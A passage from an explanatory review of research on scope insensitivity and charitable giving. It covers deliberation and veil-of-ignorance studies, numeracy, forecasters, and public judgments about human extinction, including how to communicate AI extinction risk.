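| Rate four considerations | 50 | 54 | 114 | 131 |

(The paper's text swaps the means of the two Israeli deliberation groups who read about one child. The combined average it reports fits the arrangement in its chart, which the table follows.)

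Without instructions, Israeli students offered much less for eight children than for one, and b was about −0.24. With either kind of deliberation, b was about 0.05. In Sweden, b rose from about −0.03 to 0.08. The change in the amounts offered was statistically significant in Israel (p = 0.009) but not in Sweden (p = 0.22). The share of Swedes willing to give anything to the single child fell from 78% to 68% with deliberation, but this drop was only just significant (p = 0.049).

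Deliberation removed most of the compassion fade but left people with little sensitivity to scale. In Israel, people who deliberated offered 12% more for eight children than for one, and in Sweden they offered 19% more, but neither difference was reliable.

Moche and colleagues conclude that deliberation is counterproductive because it lowers donations to the single child without reliably raising donations to the group. Their data support the claim about the single child better than the claim about the group. In Israel, the average offer fell by 18 shekels for one child and rose by 13 for eight (p = 0.076). In Sweden, the average offer for the group also rose by 11 kronor, though this could easily be chance. Averaged over the two appeals, offers fell by only about 5% in Israel and 3% in Sweden, and neither fall was reliable. Deliberation may have moved money from the single child to the group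 as much as it reduced generosity.

The results also depend on whether participants favor the single child to begin with. The large replication of Kogut and Ritov's study found no such preference, so deliberation would have had less to correct among those participants. Swedish participants found the appeal for one child more realistic than the appeal for eight, which may have affected how they responded to the instructions.

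Guided deliberation did no better overall than simply telling people to think. This may be because two of the four considerations, empathy and identification, directed attention back to feelings. It may also be because people could rate all four as important without deciding which should matter most. Moche and colleagues suggest asking people to rank the considerations instead.

Similar instructions seem to work better when people can see the tradeoff. Moche and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Daniel Bartels in which deliberation reduced proportion dominance, and research by Cryder and others in which it reduced a preference for attractive victims. In one of Cryder's experiments, people considered how much attractiveness and need should matter before choosing whom to help, and attractiveness influenced them less than in experiments that only asked for careful thought. Participants in both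 sets of studies had the relevant information about the alternatives. Someone who sees only eight sick children may agree that numbers matter and still not know how that number should affect the size of a gift.

### Reasoning without knowing who you are

Veil-of-ignorance reasoning gives people a rule for using the number. They ask themselves what they would want if they knew the situation but not which person in it they would be.

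Suppose ten people are in danger and a rescue team can save either one of them or the other nine. If the decision maker had an equal chance of being any of the ten, their own chance of survival would be 10% if the team saved the one and 90% if it saved the nine. Doubling the number saved doubles that chance, so if people value survival in proportion to its probability, b is 1.

In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested the exercise in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. People first answered from behind the veil, then made an ordinary decision about the same case. Those who had done the exercise were more likely to favour the greater good in a medical dilemma, a classic philosophical dilemma and a policy question about self-driving cars. They were also more likely to direct a real donation to the more effective of two charities.

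The researchers' further tests indicated that anchoring, reasoning about probabilities and imagining other people's perspectives in general could not explain the results, so impartiality itself seems to have mattered. This evidence is stronger than the priming study's because the samples were much larger and the exercise is obviously related to the decision.

This evidence still doesn't show how strongly people respond to scale. Participants generally chose between two options, which made the numbers easier to compare, and the experiments did not vary the numbers systematically. If 60% of people choose to save nine instead of one, b could have almost any positive value. Some dilemmas involved harming one person to save others, and someone may become more willing to accept that harm without changing how much more they value saving ten people than saving five.

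The philosophical case for the exercise depends on how people should choose behind the veil. John Harsanyi argued that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and seek the best average outcome, which makes the number of people affected matter. John Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of a society should not use such probabilities and should protect whoever would be worst off. Huang and colleagues told participants that they had an equal chance of being each person. That is a reasonable way to express impartiality, but it also assumes much of Harsanyi's answer, so people who object to adding up lives would probably reject it. Lindauer and colleagues found that an argument that doesn't use the veil, Singer's pond, can also persuade people to help, but it gives little guidance on how much more to do for a hundred children than for one.

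The answer also depends on whom the exercise places behind the veil. In the refugee experiment, an aid programme could save 4,500 people from a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. If people imagine being a random resident of each camp in turn, their chance of rescue is 41% in the small camp and 1.8% in the large one, so the exercise would strengthen proportion dominance. If they imagine being a random person from the two camps combined, their chance is 1.7% whichever camp receives the aid, so neither programme has an advantage. An exercise that compares programmes should include everyone whom either one might help.

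## Who responds to scale without help?

b for a whole group of donors can be close to zero even if some of them give more as the number of victims rises, because others may give less. People might be able to learn whatever makes some donors respond to scale. Researchers have looked for people who respond to scale among those who are good with numbers, those committed to a cause, and successful forecasters.

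### Measuring skill with numbers

Researchers measure numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with short tests. A scale published by the psychologist Ellen Peters and others in 2007 has 15 questions, and a person's score is the number of correct answers. One question is how many of 10,000 people are likely to catch a virus if the chance of infection is 0.0005 (the answer is five).

Researchers measure confidence with numbers by asking people to rate themselves, for instance on how good they are at working with fractions. Confident people tend to be more skilled, but many people have one without the other. In 2019 Peters and colleagues reported that these mismatched people had the worst outcomes in managing money and in living with lupus, a chronic disease. They reasoned that skilled people who lack confidence give up on numerical tasks too early, while confident people who lack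 skill persist and make mistakes they don't notice.

Skill with numbers seems to affect more than comprehension. According to *Beyond Comprehension*, a review of this research, more numerate people distinguish better between levels of risk and are less influenced by their mood and the wording of a problem. They also report stronger feelings about numbers. If people respond flatly to large death tolls because numbers evoke no feeling, numerate people should be an exception.

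### What numerate donors respond to

Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2011), in *Numeracy as a precursor to pro-social behavior*, asked 174 people to imagine donating to one starving child from a group of 100. Half read that the child was "one out of 100" and half read "one percent out of 100". They then split participants by their scores on the 15-question test. The less numerate group answered 6 to 12 questions correctly, so many of its members were reasonably good with numbers.

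Less numerate people offered more when they read "one out of 100" than when they read "one percent out of 100", by 0.59 standard deviations (p < 0.01). The researchers analysed logarithms of the offers, and if these were natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the typical offer was about two and a half times as large. The wording made almost no difference to what more numerate people offered (0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.82). However, this difference between the groups appeared only when the researchers split participants into two halves by numeracy, not when they used the full range of scores. "One percent out of 100" is also an odd way to describe a child and may have confused people.

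This first experiment tested only the format, since the appeal always concerned one child out of 100. Dickert and colleagues ran a second experiment with 168 people, in which the donation would help either one or five children out of 100. They also varied whether participants saw photographs of the children. People who saw photographs offered more for one child than for five, while those who saw none offered more for five. The logarithms imply a b of about −0.3 with photographs and 0.4 without, but with about 40 people per group, either difference could be due to chance.

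More numerate people did not respond more strongly to the number of children. The reversal between appeals with and without photographs did not differ reliably between the two numeracy groups in a direct test (p = 0.67), although it was statistically significant only among less numerate people (p = 0.05). These results therefore do not establish that numeracy protects donors from the influence of a single face.

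The groups did differ in what their offers were related to. Among more numerate people, the size of an offer correlated strongly with how much they thought it would help (0.59) but hardly at all with how clearly they could picture the victims (0.03). Among less numerate people, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.29. More numerate people who pictured the victims more clearly tended to think their donation would help less. Dickert and colleagues suggest that these people were thinking about how small a share of the 100 children they could help. As in Cryder and colleagues' experiments, though, participants answered these questions after making their offers, so their answers may partly be justifications for what they offered.

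In *Same numbers, different meanings*, Kleber, Dickert and colleagues (2013) provide more direct support for the idea that numerate people attend to proportions. In three studies, they compared the influence of the number of people a donation could help, the total number in need, and the proportion helped. More numerate people offered more to projects that would help a larger proportion. Less numerate people ignored the proportion and tended to offer more as either of the other two numbers rose.

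Suppose one project helps 100 people out of 1,000 in need and another helps 200 out of 10,000. On these results, more numerate donors would favour the first project because it helps 10% of those in need instead of 2%, while less numerate donors would favour the second because it helps twice as many people. Skill with numbers would then make donors more prone to proportion dominance and less sensitive to the number of lives saved.

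But less numerate donors aren't reliably better judges. They also respond to the total number of people in need, so they might give more to a project that helps 90 people out of 100,000 than to one that helps 100 out of 1,000. They may be sensitive to the size of a problem but not to how much of it their gift solves.

In *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, Mata (2016) attributes the preference for high proportions to faulty deliberation. In his two studies, people who showed this preference, for example by valuing 10 lives saved out of 10 above 10 saved out of 100, were less likely to reflect on their answers. Calculating a proportion and asking whether it should matter are different abilities, so this finding need not conflict with Kleber and colleagues' results, although it seems to. A donor can work out that 10 out of 100 is 10% without asking whether the other 90 people should make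 the 10 less worth saving.

People who are good with numbers showed the same weakness in a gambling experiment. In 2006 Peters and colleagues described a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. Some people read that they would otherwise win nothing, and others that they would otherwise lose 5 cents. Among the more numerate, those who read about the loss rated the bet as more attractive than those who didn't, although the loss makes it worse. The small loss apparently made $9 feel like a large prize by comparison. Numbers can therefore arouse feelings in numerate people, but those feelings may respond to a comparison that shouldn't affect the decision.

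### Does caring about a cause help?

Commitment might matter more than skill. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Ezra Markowitz, Paul Slovic and colleagues report three experiments with American students, who said afterwards whether they considered themselves environmentalists. In the first, 181 students were told about a plan to rebuild 450 breeding platforms for wood storks after a hurricane. In the second, 212 were asked for money to protect either one named polar bear or polar bears in general. Donations in both experiments were hypothetical. In the third, 171 students could donate any of the $5 they had just earned to help one, two or eight named pandas.

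| Appeal | Mean donation, non-environmentalists | Mean donation, environmentalists |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, population of 1,100 storks | $14.46 | $18.08 |
| Platforms, population of 25,000 storks | $9.49 | $19.00 |
| One polar bear | $6.21 | $6.73 |
| Polar bears in general | $4.64 | $6.97 |
| One panda | $3.50 | $2.50 |
| Two pandas | $2.83 | $3.30 |
| Eight pandas | $2.25 | $2.93 |

Non-environmentalists gave less to the larger group of animals in every experiment, with correlations of about −0.2 to −0.25 between group size and donation. Environmentalists' donations did not change reliably in any experiment. The evidence for a difference between environmentalists and non-environmentalists was strongest for the pandas (p = 0.03), weaker for the polar bears (p = 0.08) and weakest for the storks (p = 0.13). The difference was clearer when the researchers asked whether people were willing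 to volunteer for the storks (p = 0.04) or donate for the bears (p = 0.02), instead of how much they would give.

Environmentalists still showed little sensitivity to scale. They gave 17% more for eight pandas than for one, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Their b was about 0.08, compared with −0.21 for the other students. Environmentalists also gave a dollar less than non-environmentalists for a single panda, so their donations had less room to fall. The letters stated the same total financial need for one panda as for eight, so donors had little reason to give more for eight.

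These experiments can't show that commitment prevents compassion fade, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be environmentalists. Environmentalists may know more about threats to wildlife, or may be less discouraged when they think their contribution is small. Markowitz and colleagues favour the explanation that people rely less on quick feelings when they care about the outcome. They point to earlier research on refugees and car brakes, in which people who placed a high value on saving lives were also less prone to psychophysical numbing. But that research also measured people's values without changing them, so it can't show that the values caused the difference.

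Another problem is that people were asked whether they were environmentalists after they had donated. Suppose the letter about eight pandas made generous donors more likely to call themselves environmentalists than the letter about one panda did. Fewer generous people would then be left among the non-environmentalists who read about eight pandas, so that group's average donation would be lower even if the number of pandas had no effect on what anyone gave. In the panda experiment, where the question about identity came soon after a real donation, 51% called themselves environmentalists. In the other two experiments, where it followed unrelated questions, 32% and 36% did. The panda group may have contained more environmentalists because the researchers recruited it in public places. Asking everyone about their identity a few weeks before the experiment would have removed the doubt.

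It would also help to test environmentalists on two causes, such as pandas and sick children. If they show compassion fade for the children but not for the pandas, the explanation is probably their commitment to the cause. If they show it for neither, they may simply be more reflective people. To find out whether commitment can produce sensitivity to scale, researchers would have to increase commitment in some participants and then vary the number of victims. Markowitz and colleagues suggest encouraging small first commitments and direct contact with nature. They did not try either, but both would suit such an experiment.

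### Forecasters and time windows

Forecasting offers a cleaner test because some patterns of answers are plainly unreasonable. A government can't fall within three months without also falling within six, so the probability for six months must be at least as high. It should usually be noticeably higher, unless nearly all the danger comes in the first three months. Researchers can ask some people about three months and others about six, then check whether the answers differ by a sensible amount.

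Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock used this test on participants in a large forecasting tournament they led from 2011 to 2015 with funding from the US intelligence community. They compared ordinary forecasters with "superforecasters", roughly the most accurate 2% each year. One question concerned the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report the results in *Superforecasting* (2015). The last column below shows what the six-month answer would be if the risk were the same in both three-month periods.

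| Forecasters | Chance within three months | Chance within six months | Six months, if the risk stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

Taken together, the ordinary forecasters' answers imply that a government with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three if it survived, which is hard to justify. The superforecasters responded to the length of the window even though each of them saw only one. Their answers imply that the risk would drop from 15% to about 11%, which is plausible.

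Tetlock suspects that some superforecasters have asked themselves about other time windows so often that they now do it automatically. If so, others might learn the habit. But the tournament selected superforecasters for their accuracy, and they also scored higher than other participants on tests of numeracy and reasoning, so they may have been sensitive to time windows before they practised.

It also doesn't show how much they value preventing harm. Expected deaths depend on both the probability of a disaster and the number of people it would kill. A forecaster could correctly judge that a famine is twice as likely within a year as within six months, yet offer the same donation whether it threatens 10,000 people or a million. Forecasters also eventually learn from events how good their forecasts were, and the tournament scored every participant accordingly, but nobody tells donors when their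 gifts gave too little weight to the number of people at risk.

### Presenting numbers to less numerate readers

Few readers are superforecasters, so it matters how communicators present numbers. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a recent review by Peters and colleagues, argues that people often want numbers but need them in a form they can use. It recommends reducing the effort a number requires (for instance, by doing the arithmetic for the reader), respecting how people naturally process numbers, and helping readers feel what a number means.

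Kleber, Florack and Chladek (2016), in *How to present donations*, showed 56 students eight products, from concert tickets to refrigerators, each with 15% of the price going to charity. Some students saw the donation as a percentage, and others saw it already worked out in money, such as €60 for a €400 stove. Less numerate students were more interested in buying when they saw the amount of money (p = 0.01), while more numerate students showed no reliable difference (p = 0.19). A second experiment had a similar result.

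The students' interest in buying doesn't show whether they understood the donation better, because the format of a number can change how people respond to it without helping them judge it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Numeracy*, an article about Peters's research, reports that less numerate people see more risk in a "1 in 100" chance than in a "1 percent" chance. Switching every health warning from percentages to frequencies might therefore raise these readers' overall concern (a) without making them more sensitive to the size of the risk (b).

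Frequencies also need the same denominator. Less numerate people tend to give too much weight to the first number in a ratio, so "10 in 1,000" may look worse to them than "1 in 100". Writing two risks as "10 in 1,000" and "20 in 1,000" lets readers compare the first numbers directly.

Leaving out less important figures can also help. In 2007, Peters and colleagues compared ways of presenting information about hospital quality. People understood more and chose better hospitals when they saw only the most relevant figures, and less numerate people benefited most from some of the simpler formats. Using scales on which a higher number always meant better care, as most people expect, also helped. Labels such as "poor" and "good" can convey what a score means, but whoever writes them decides where "good" begins. A perspective sentence can also convey what a number means, without grading it.

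The Herrin survey offered residents a reduction of either 0.04 or 2.43 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Few people can picture 0.04 of a death, and most would need a calculator to work out how many times larger 2.43 is. In a state of 10 million people, the same reductions would prevent 4 and 243 deaths a year, and readers can see at once that the second is far larger. But someone in a town of 10,000 also needs to know that these figures cover the whole state, or they will greatly overestimate the danger at home.

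## Do these techniques change how people judge human extinction?

Researchers have tried side-by-side comparison, a form of unit asking, and lessons in weighing probabilities against consequences on judgments about human extinction, the extreme case of scale. Some of these techniques changed people's answers to particular questions, but people did not give extinction higher priority in either of the two experiments that measured priorities. The right answer is also harder to identify than it was for seabirds, because it depends partly on how much the lives of people not yet born should count.

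### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater.

There are several reasons to agree with Parfit. In *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, Coghlan traces Parfit's view mainly to his hope for progress in moral philosophy, which extinction would end. Coghlan adds that science, art and human relationships would also be lost. Beckstead, Singer and Wage stress the number of lives that extinction would prevent. If the prehistoric eruption of Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, had wiped out humanity, they argue, the deaths at the time would seem trivial beside the loss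 of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction in studies with a reported total of 2,507 people. They replaced Parfit's nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

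Different groups read different versions of the comparison. One was about zebras instead of people, and in another the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population but not from extinction. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived.

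| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

The British study had 1,251 participants and the American study had 855. Compared with the plain description, every other version significantly increased the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, except the sterility version in the American sample (p = 0.059). Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad after reading the plain description, compared with 77% after reading the version with a very good future.

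These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, who made up between 10% and 22% of each British group. Counting them as people who did not find extinction uniquely bad lowers the British figures to 19% for the plain description, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the very good future, but does not change their order.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally concentrate on the immediate suffering and death and neglect what follows. The reminder's effect is good evidence for this, because the reminder added almost nothing that participants couldn't have worked out themselves. But participants could also tell from it what the researchers considered important, and some may have answered to please them. The explanation doesn't easily account for the sterility result, in which most people still thought the first 80% mattered more even though nobody died.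 They may have been thinking of the grief of people who couldn't have children.

Besides describing a happier future, the last version guaranteed that humanity would return to its original size after losing 80% of its people, and it mentioned the permanent loss of knowledge and culture only under extinction. Someone who read the plain description might have doubted that civilisation would recover from 6 billion deaths, and so attributed much of the long-term loss to the first 80% of deaths. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 50% to 77% was due to the happier future alone.

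In both the American and British samples, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The odds ratio in the American sample was a modest 1.2. For the British sample, Schubert and colleagues report 1.6, but the regression coefficient beside it implies about 1.16. These are correlations, so they don't show that making people reflect would change their answers.

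The strongest agreement with Parfit came from 71 people recruited mainly through the effective altruism movement, all of whom named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who read the plain description and gave the usual ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. They may have chosen the cause because they already held this view, or adopted the view through their involvement in it.

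Schubert (2019) wrote in a blog post about the research that the public's views on the badness of extinction may be "relatively unstable". A four-sentence reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. It is therefore risky to quote either the 23% or the 77% as what the public believes.

### Why the usual answer is not simply scope insensitivity

Suppose someone cares only about people now alive and values every life equally. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. This person would judge the first loss to be four times as bad as the second, which is wrong by Parfit's standard even though they are perfectly sensitive to scale.

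The power function used for the bird study supports the same point. If the badness of N deaths is a × N^b, the first 80% of deaths account for 0.8^b of the total badness.

| Sensitivity (b) | Share of the total badness in the first 80% of deaths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.34 (the Herrin survey) | 93% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 3.1 | 50% |

Scope insensitivity makes the first 80% of deaths seem even worse relative to the last 20%, but correcting it doesn't make the last 20% matter more. If only present deaths count, the exponent b would have to exceed 3.1 for that to happen. In Parfit's original version, where 99% die, b would have to exceed about 69 for the last 1% to matter more. Participants also saw all the outcomes together, so joint evaluation would not add a missing comparison.

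What can reverse the answer is counting future people. Let F be the number of future lives that extinction would prevent and v the weight of one such life relative to a present one. If humanity would otherwise recover fully, the last 20% is worse than the first 80% when

1.6 billion + v × F > 6.4 billion

or when v × F is more than 4.8 billion. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he considers conservative, of at least 10^16 future lives. At that number, a future life would need to count for only about a two-millionth as much as a present one. A person who gives future lives any appreciable weight, expects a future anywhere near that long, and still thinks the first 80% is worse could fairly be called insensitive to scale. A person who sets v at zero could not.

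Philosophers have long disagreed about whether v should be zero. Mogensen (2023) surveys the main positions in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Someone who wants to maximise total happiness gives great weight to good future lives. According to the "procreation asymmetry", adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. The claim about happy lives is known as the principle of neutrality.

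Neutrality has awkward consequences. Consider three possible worlds, with numbers for how well each person's life goes:

| World | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | never born |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

World 3 differs from World 1 only by an extra good life, so neutrality implies that it is not better than World 1. World 3 is better than World 2, because it has more total happiness and shares it equally. World 2 therefore can't be better than World 1, even though Ann is better off in it and Ben has a life worth living. Adding Ben's supposedly neutral life has cancelled Ann's gain. Mogensen points out that neutrality could cancel other reasons for wanting humanity to survive in the same way, which makes neutrality harder to reconcile with the belief that extinction would be a great loss.

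Others make the case without relying on future happiness. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, as a great painting is, and that people should want it to continue for that reason. Mogensen doubts that this settles the matter, given how humans have treated one another and other species. But Frick's argument offers a reason to agree with Parfit without adding up future lives.

Evidence is mixed on whether the public thinks adding a happy person makes the world better. The 183 Americans asked this in Schubert and colleagues' first study gave an average answer of 4.45 out of 7, barely above the midpoint. In *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Few people have had reason to consider the question before a researcher asks it, and their answers may well depend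 on the example used.

### How likely would extinction have to be?

People may agree that extinction would be terrible but still give it low priority because they think it is very unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of this possibility, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China.

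About two-thirds of participants in each country said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, while fewer than 10% said it would be good. In the first American study, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Participants in another American sample considered governments the most capable of reducing it and ordinary citizens the least.

Participants also stated how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority (the "required likelihood").

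| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 185 | 143 |
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
| Required likelihood above own estimate | 71% | 64% |

Neither difference between the countries was statistically significant. The American estimate is for the next 100 years and the Chinese one is for this century, and the wording of such questions can change the answers a good deal. But a median of 5% or 15% rules out the idea that most people neglect extinction because they consider it practically impossible.

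The required likelihoods are strangely high, since a 30% chance that 8 billion people will die amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths. Coleman and colleagues say it is unclear why people set them so high. Other answers suggest that people don't treat them as real thresholds. Of the same 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction *should* be the very highest priority of governments and society. Since 71% also set a required likelihood above their own estimate, at least a third of the sample must have done both.

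People judged extinction much less important when they had to compare it with other problems. In a separate study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues from 1 (most important) to 8.

| Issue | Mean rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
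| Reducing the risk of extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transport | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

The ranking is better evidence about priorities than the 63%, because people can say that several things should come first if they don't have to choose between them. But respondents were sharply divided about extinction, which its sixth-place rank doesn't show. If they had spread it evenly across all eight ranks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.3. It was 2.73, so many people must have ranked extinction near the top and many others near the bottom. A campaign designed for the average respondent would therefore suit fairly few people.

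### Starting with a city

In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the required likelihood with a version of unit asking, which raises donations but doesn't make them scale with the number of recipients. Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely the risk would have to be before reducing it became society's highest priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world.

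When people considered the city first, the median required likelihood for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5% (p < 0.001). The share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate fell from 75% to 63%.

The answers were still far from proportional. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who required the same number of expected deaths in each case would divide the likelihood they required for the city by 8,000. Even if they demanded certainty for the city, they would require a chance of only 0.0125% for the world. An answer of 9.5% is 760 times as high, and implies that b is at most about 0.26. Participants evidently realised that extinction is worse than the loss of a city, but the experiment used only one size of city, so it can't show whether they took account of how much worse.

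Considering the city first hardly changed participants' priorities. They divided limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to 3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 among those who had considered the city first, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

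### Fifteen minutes of expected value

In another experiment two months later, people were taught a rule for combining probability with scale. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people saves 100 lives on average, so it is better than saving one person for certain.

Coleman and colleagues gave some of the 568 American participants a 10 to 15 minute lesson in expected value reasoning. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, which made precautions worth their cost. Of those taught, 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply this reasoning to the questions about extinction.

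| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 12% | 5% |
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% |
| Required likelihood above own estimate | 61% | 77% |
| Average priority for extinction (−3 to 3) | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Training made no reliable difference to how likely people said extinction would have to be to become the top priority (p = 0.46), or to the priority they gave it (p = 0.95). It did lower their estimates of the risk, so more of them thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority, even though the training was meant to strengthen the case for prevention. Perhaps the many improbable disasters in the lesson led people to think that a sensible estimate should be small.

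Coleman and colleagues offer three explanations for why people's priorities did not change. People may have failed to transfer the method from volcanoes to extinction. They may already have been approximating it, so they learned nothing from the lesson. Or their priorities may be relatively fixed, whatever they believe about likelihoods and consequences.

The first is plausible, since people can solve all three practice problems and still not know what number to assign to human extinction. The second fits poorly with required likelihoods of 20%, at least for people who think something useful can be done. The best evidence for the third is that probability estimates fell by more than half but the priority did not fall. If people had been multiplying probability by scale, the priority should have fallen too.

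### Why thresholds moved and priorities did not

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes priorities as "relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions". The published version is rightly more cautious, because the city experiment gave priorities little chance to change. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% won't make it their top priority whether they require a likelihood of 60% or 30%. The difference between the groups suggests that only about 12 in 100 people moved from thinking extinction too unlikely to thinking it likely enough. If each of them had moved two points towards prioritising extinction on the seven-point scale, the average would have risen by about 0.25. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.27 for the actual change, so the experiment can't quite exclude a rise of that size.

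Participants in that experiment also stated their priorities just after naming a required likelihood, before they were asked to estimate the risk. The researchers compared the two numbers afterwards.

The two questions also differ in evaluability. Hardly anyone has a prior opinion about whether society's threshold for extinction should be 5% or 50%, so a city of one million can serve as a reference point and pull the answer down. People do have opinions about healthcare and homelessness, so they can answer a question about priorities without consulting the threshold. The control group seems to have done this. On average it leaned towards preventing extinction, although 75% of its members had set a threshold higher than their own estimate of the likelihood.

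Priorities still varied between experiments. The two control groups answered nearly the same question about the same five issues, yet one averaged 0.54 and the other −0.68. Schubert and colleagues' 183 Americans favoured funding the prevention of extinction over areas such as education and healthcare by the equivalent of 1.43 on that scale. The samples differed and the questions were not identical, but the 1.22-point gap between the two control groups is more than ten times the effect of considering the city first. One possible cause is that, just before stating their priorities, everyone in the city experiment imagined a risk that would certainly kill the whole population if it happened. People's priorities may therefore depend on how vividly or in what context they encounter the subject, even if they ignore the arithmetic.

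### Is it a mistake to keep other priorities?

A person can put healthcare ahead of preventing extinction and still be fully sensitive to scale. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths this century is 400 million expected deaths, or about 4 million a year. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so someone who counts only present lives could reasonably think improving healthcare would prevent more deaths than trying to avert extinction.

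Whether preventing extinction would save more present lives than a health programme depends on how much the money lowers the risk. The expected number of present lives saved is the reduction in the probability of extinction multiplied by 8 billion. A programme that lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives on average, fewer than a health programme that saved 100,000 for the same cost. One that lowered the risk ten times as much would save 800,000. Coleman and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the risk could be reduced, but did not tell them how much a given sum would reduce it. They acknowledge that participants may have thought extinction could be prevented in principle but doubted that anyone knows how.

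People may also reject expected value as a guide to enormous stakes. Mogensen explains that the standard axioms of decision theory, extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, require a limit on how much any outcome can count. A person who accepts such a limit won't weigh 10^16 lives in proportion to their number. Caution doesn't clearly favour survival either, because a long future could contain vast suffering as well as vast happiness. A sufficiently cautious person might therefore consider survival riskier than extinction.

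So the low ranking of extinction is not in itself an error. Requiring a 30% likelihood before acting is harder to defend, at least for someone who values lives equally and thinks prevention can work. They should be willing to act on a much smaller risk, even if v is zero. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values life at a rate that implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios he modelled, this justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting future generations, though the right amount depends on how effective the spending is.

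Spending 1% of GDP would be a large increase, but it would leave most of a country's resources for everything else. In Coleman and colleagues' first American sample, the median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk, compared with the 2% participants thought it was spending. Participants did not have to say what should be cut to pay for this.

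## How should the risk of extinction from AI be communicated?

A warning about AI has to convey both how much harm extinction would do and how likely AI is to cause it. A 2% risk of killing all 8 billion people, for example, amounts to 160 million expected deaths. People may be unconcerned because they underestimate either the harm or the likelihood, and a message that corrects one belief may not change the other.

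In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked 4,800 Americans to rate from 1 to 10 how likely various outcomes of AI were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. Participants considered existential risks less likely than immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which is defensible. But they rated the impact of both about the same. A ten-point scale can't show whether ratings are proportional to the size of the harm, but participants could have used it to express a clear difference. Communicators therefore can't assume that the public already appreciates the size of the harm and only needs to hear the odds.

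### Two per cent or one in 30 million

Stated probabilities are even less reliable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risk of various catastrophes. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

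The graduates first answered in percentages. The institute then gave the same group about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".
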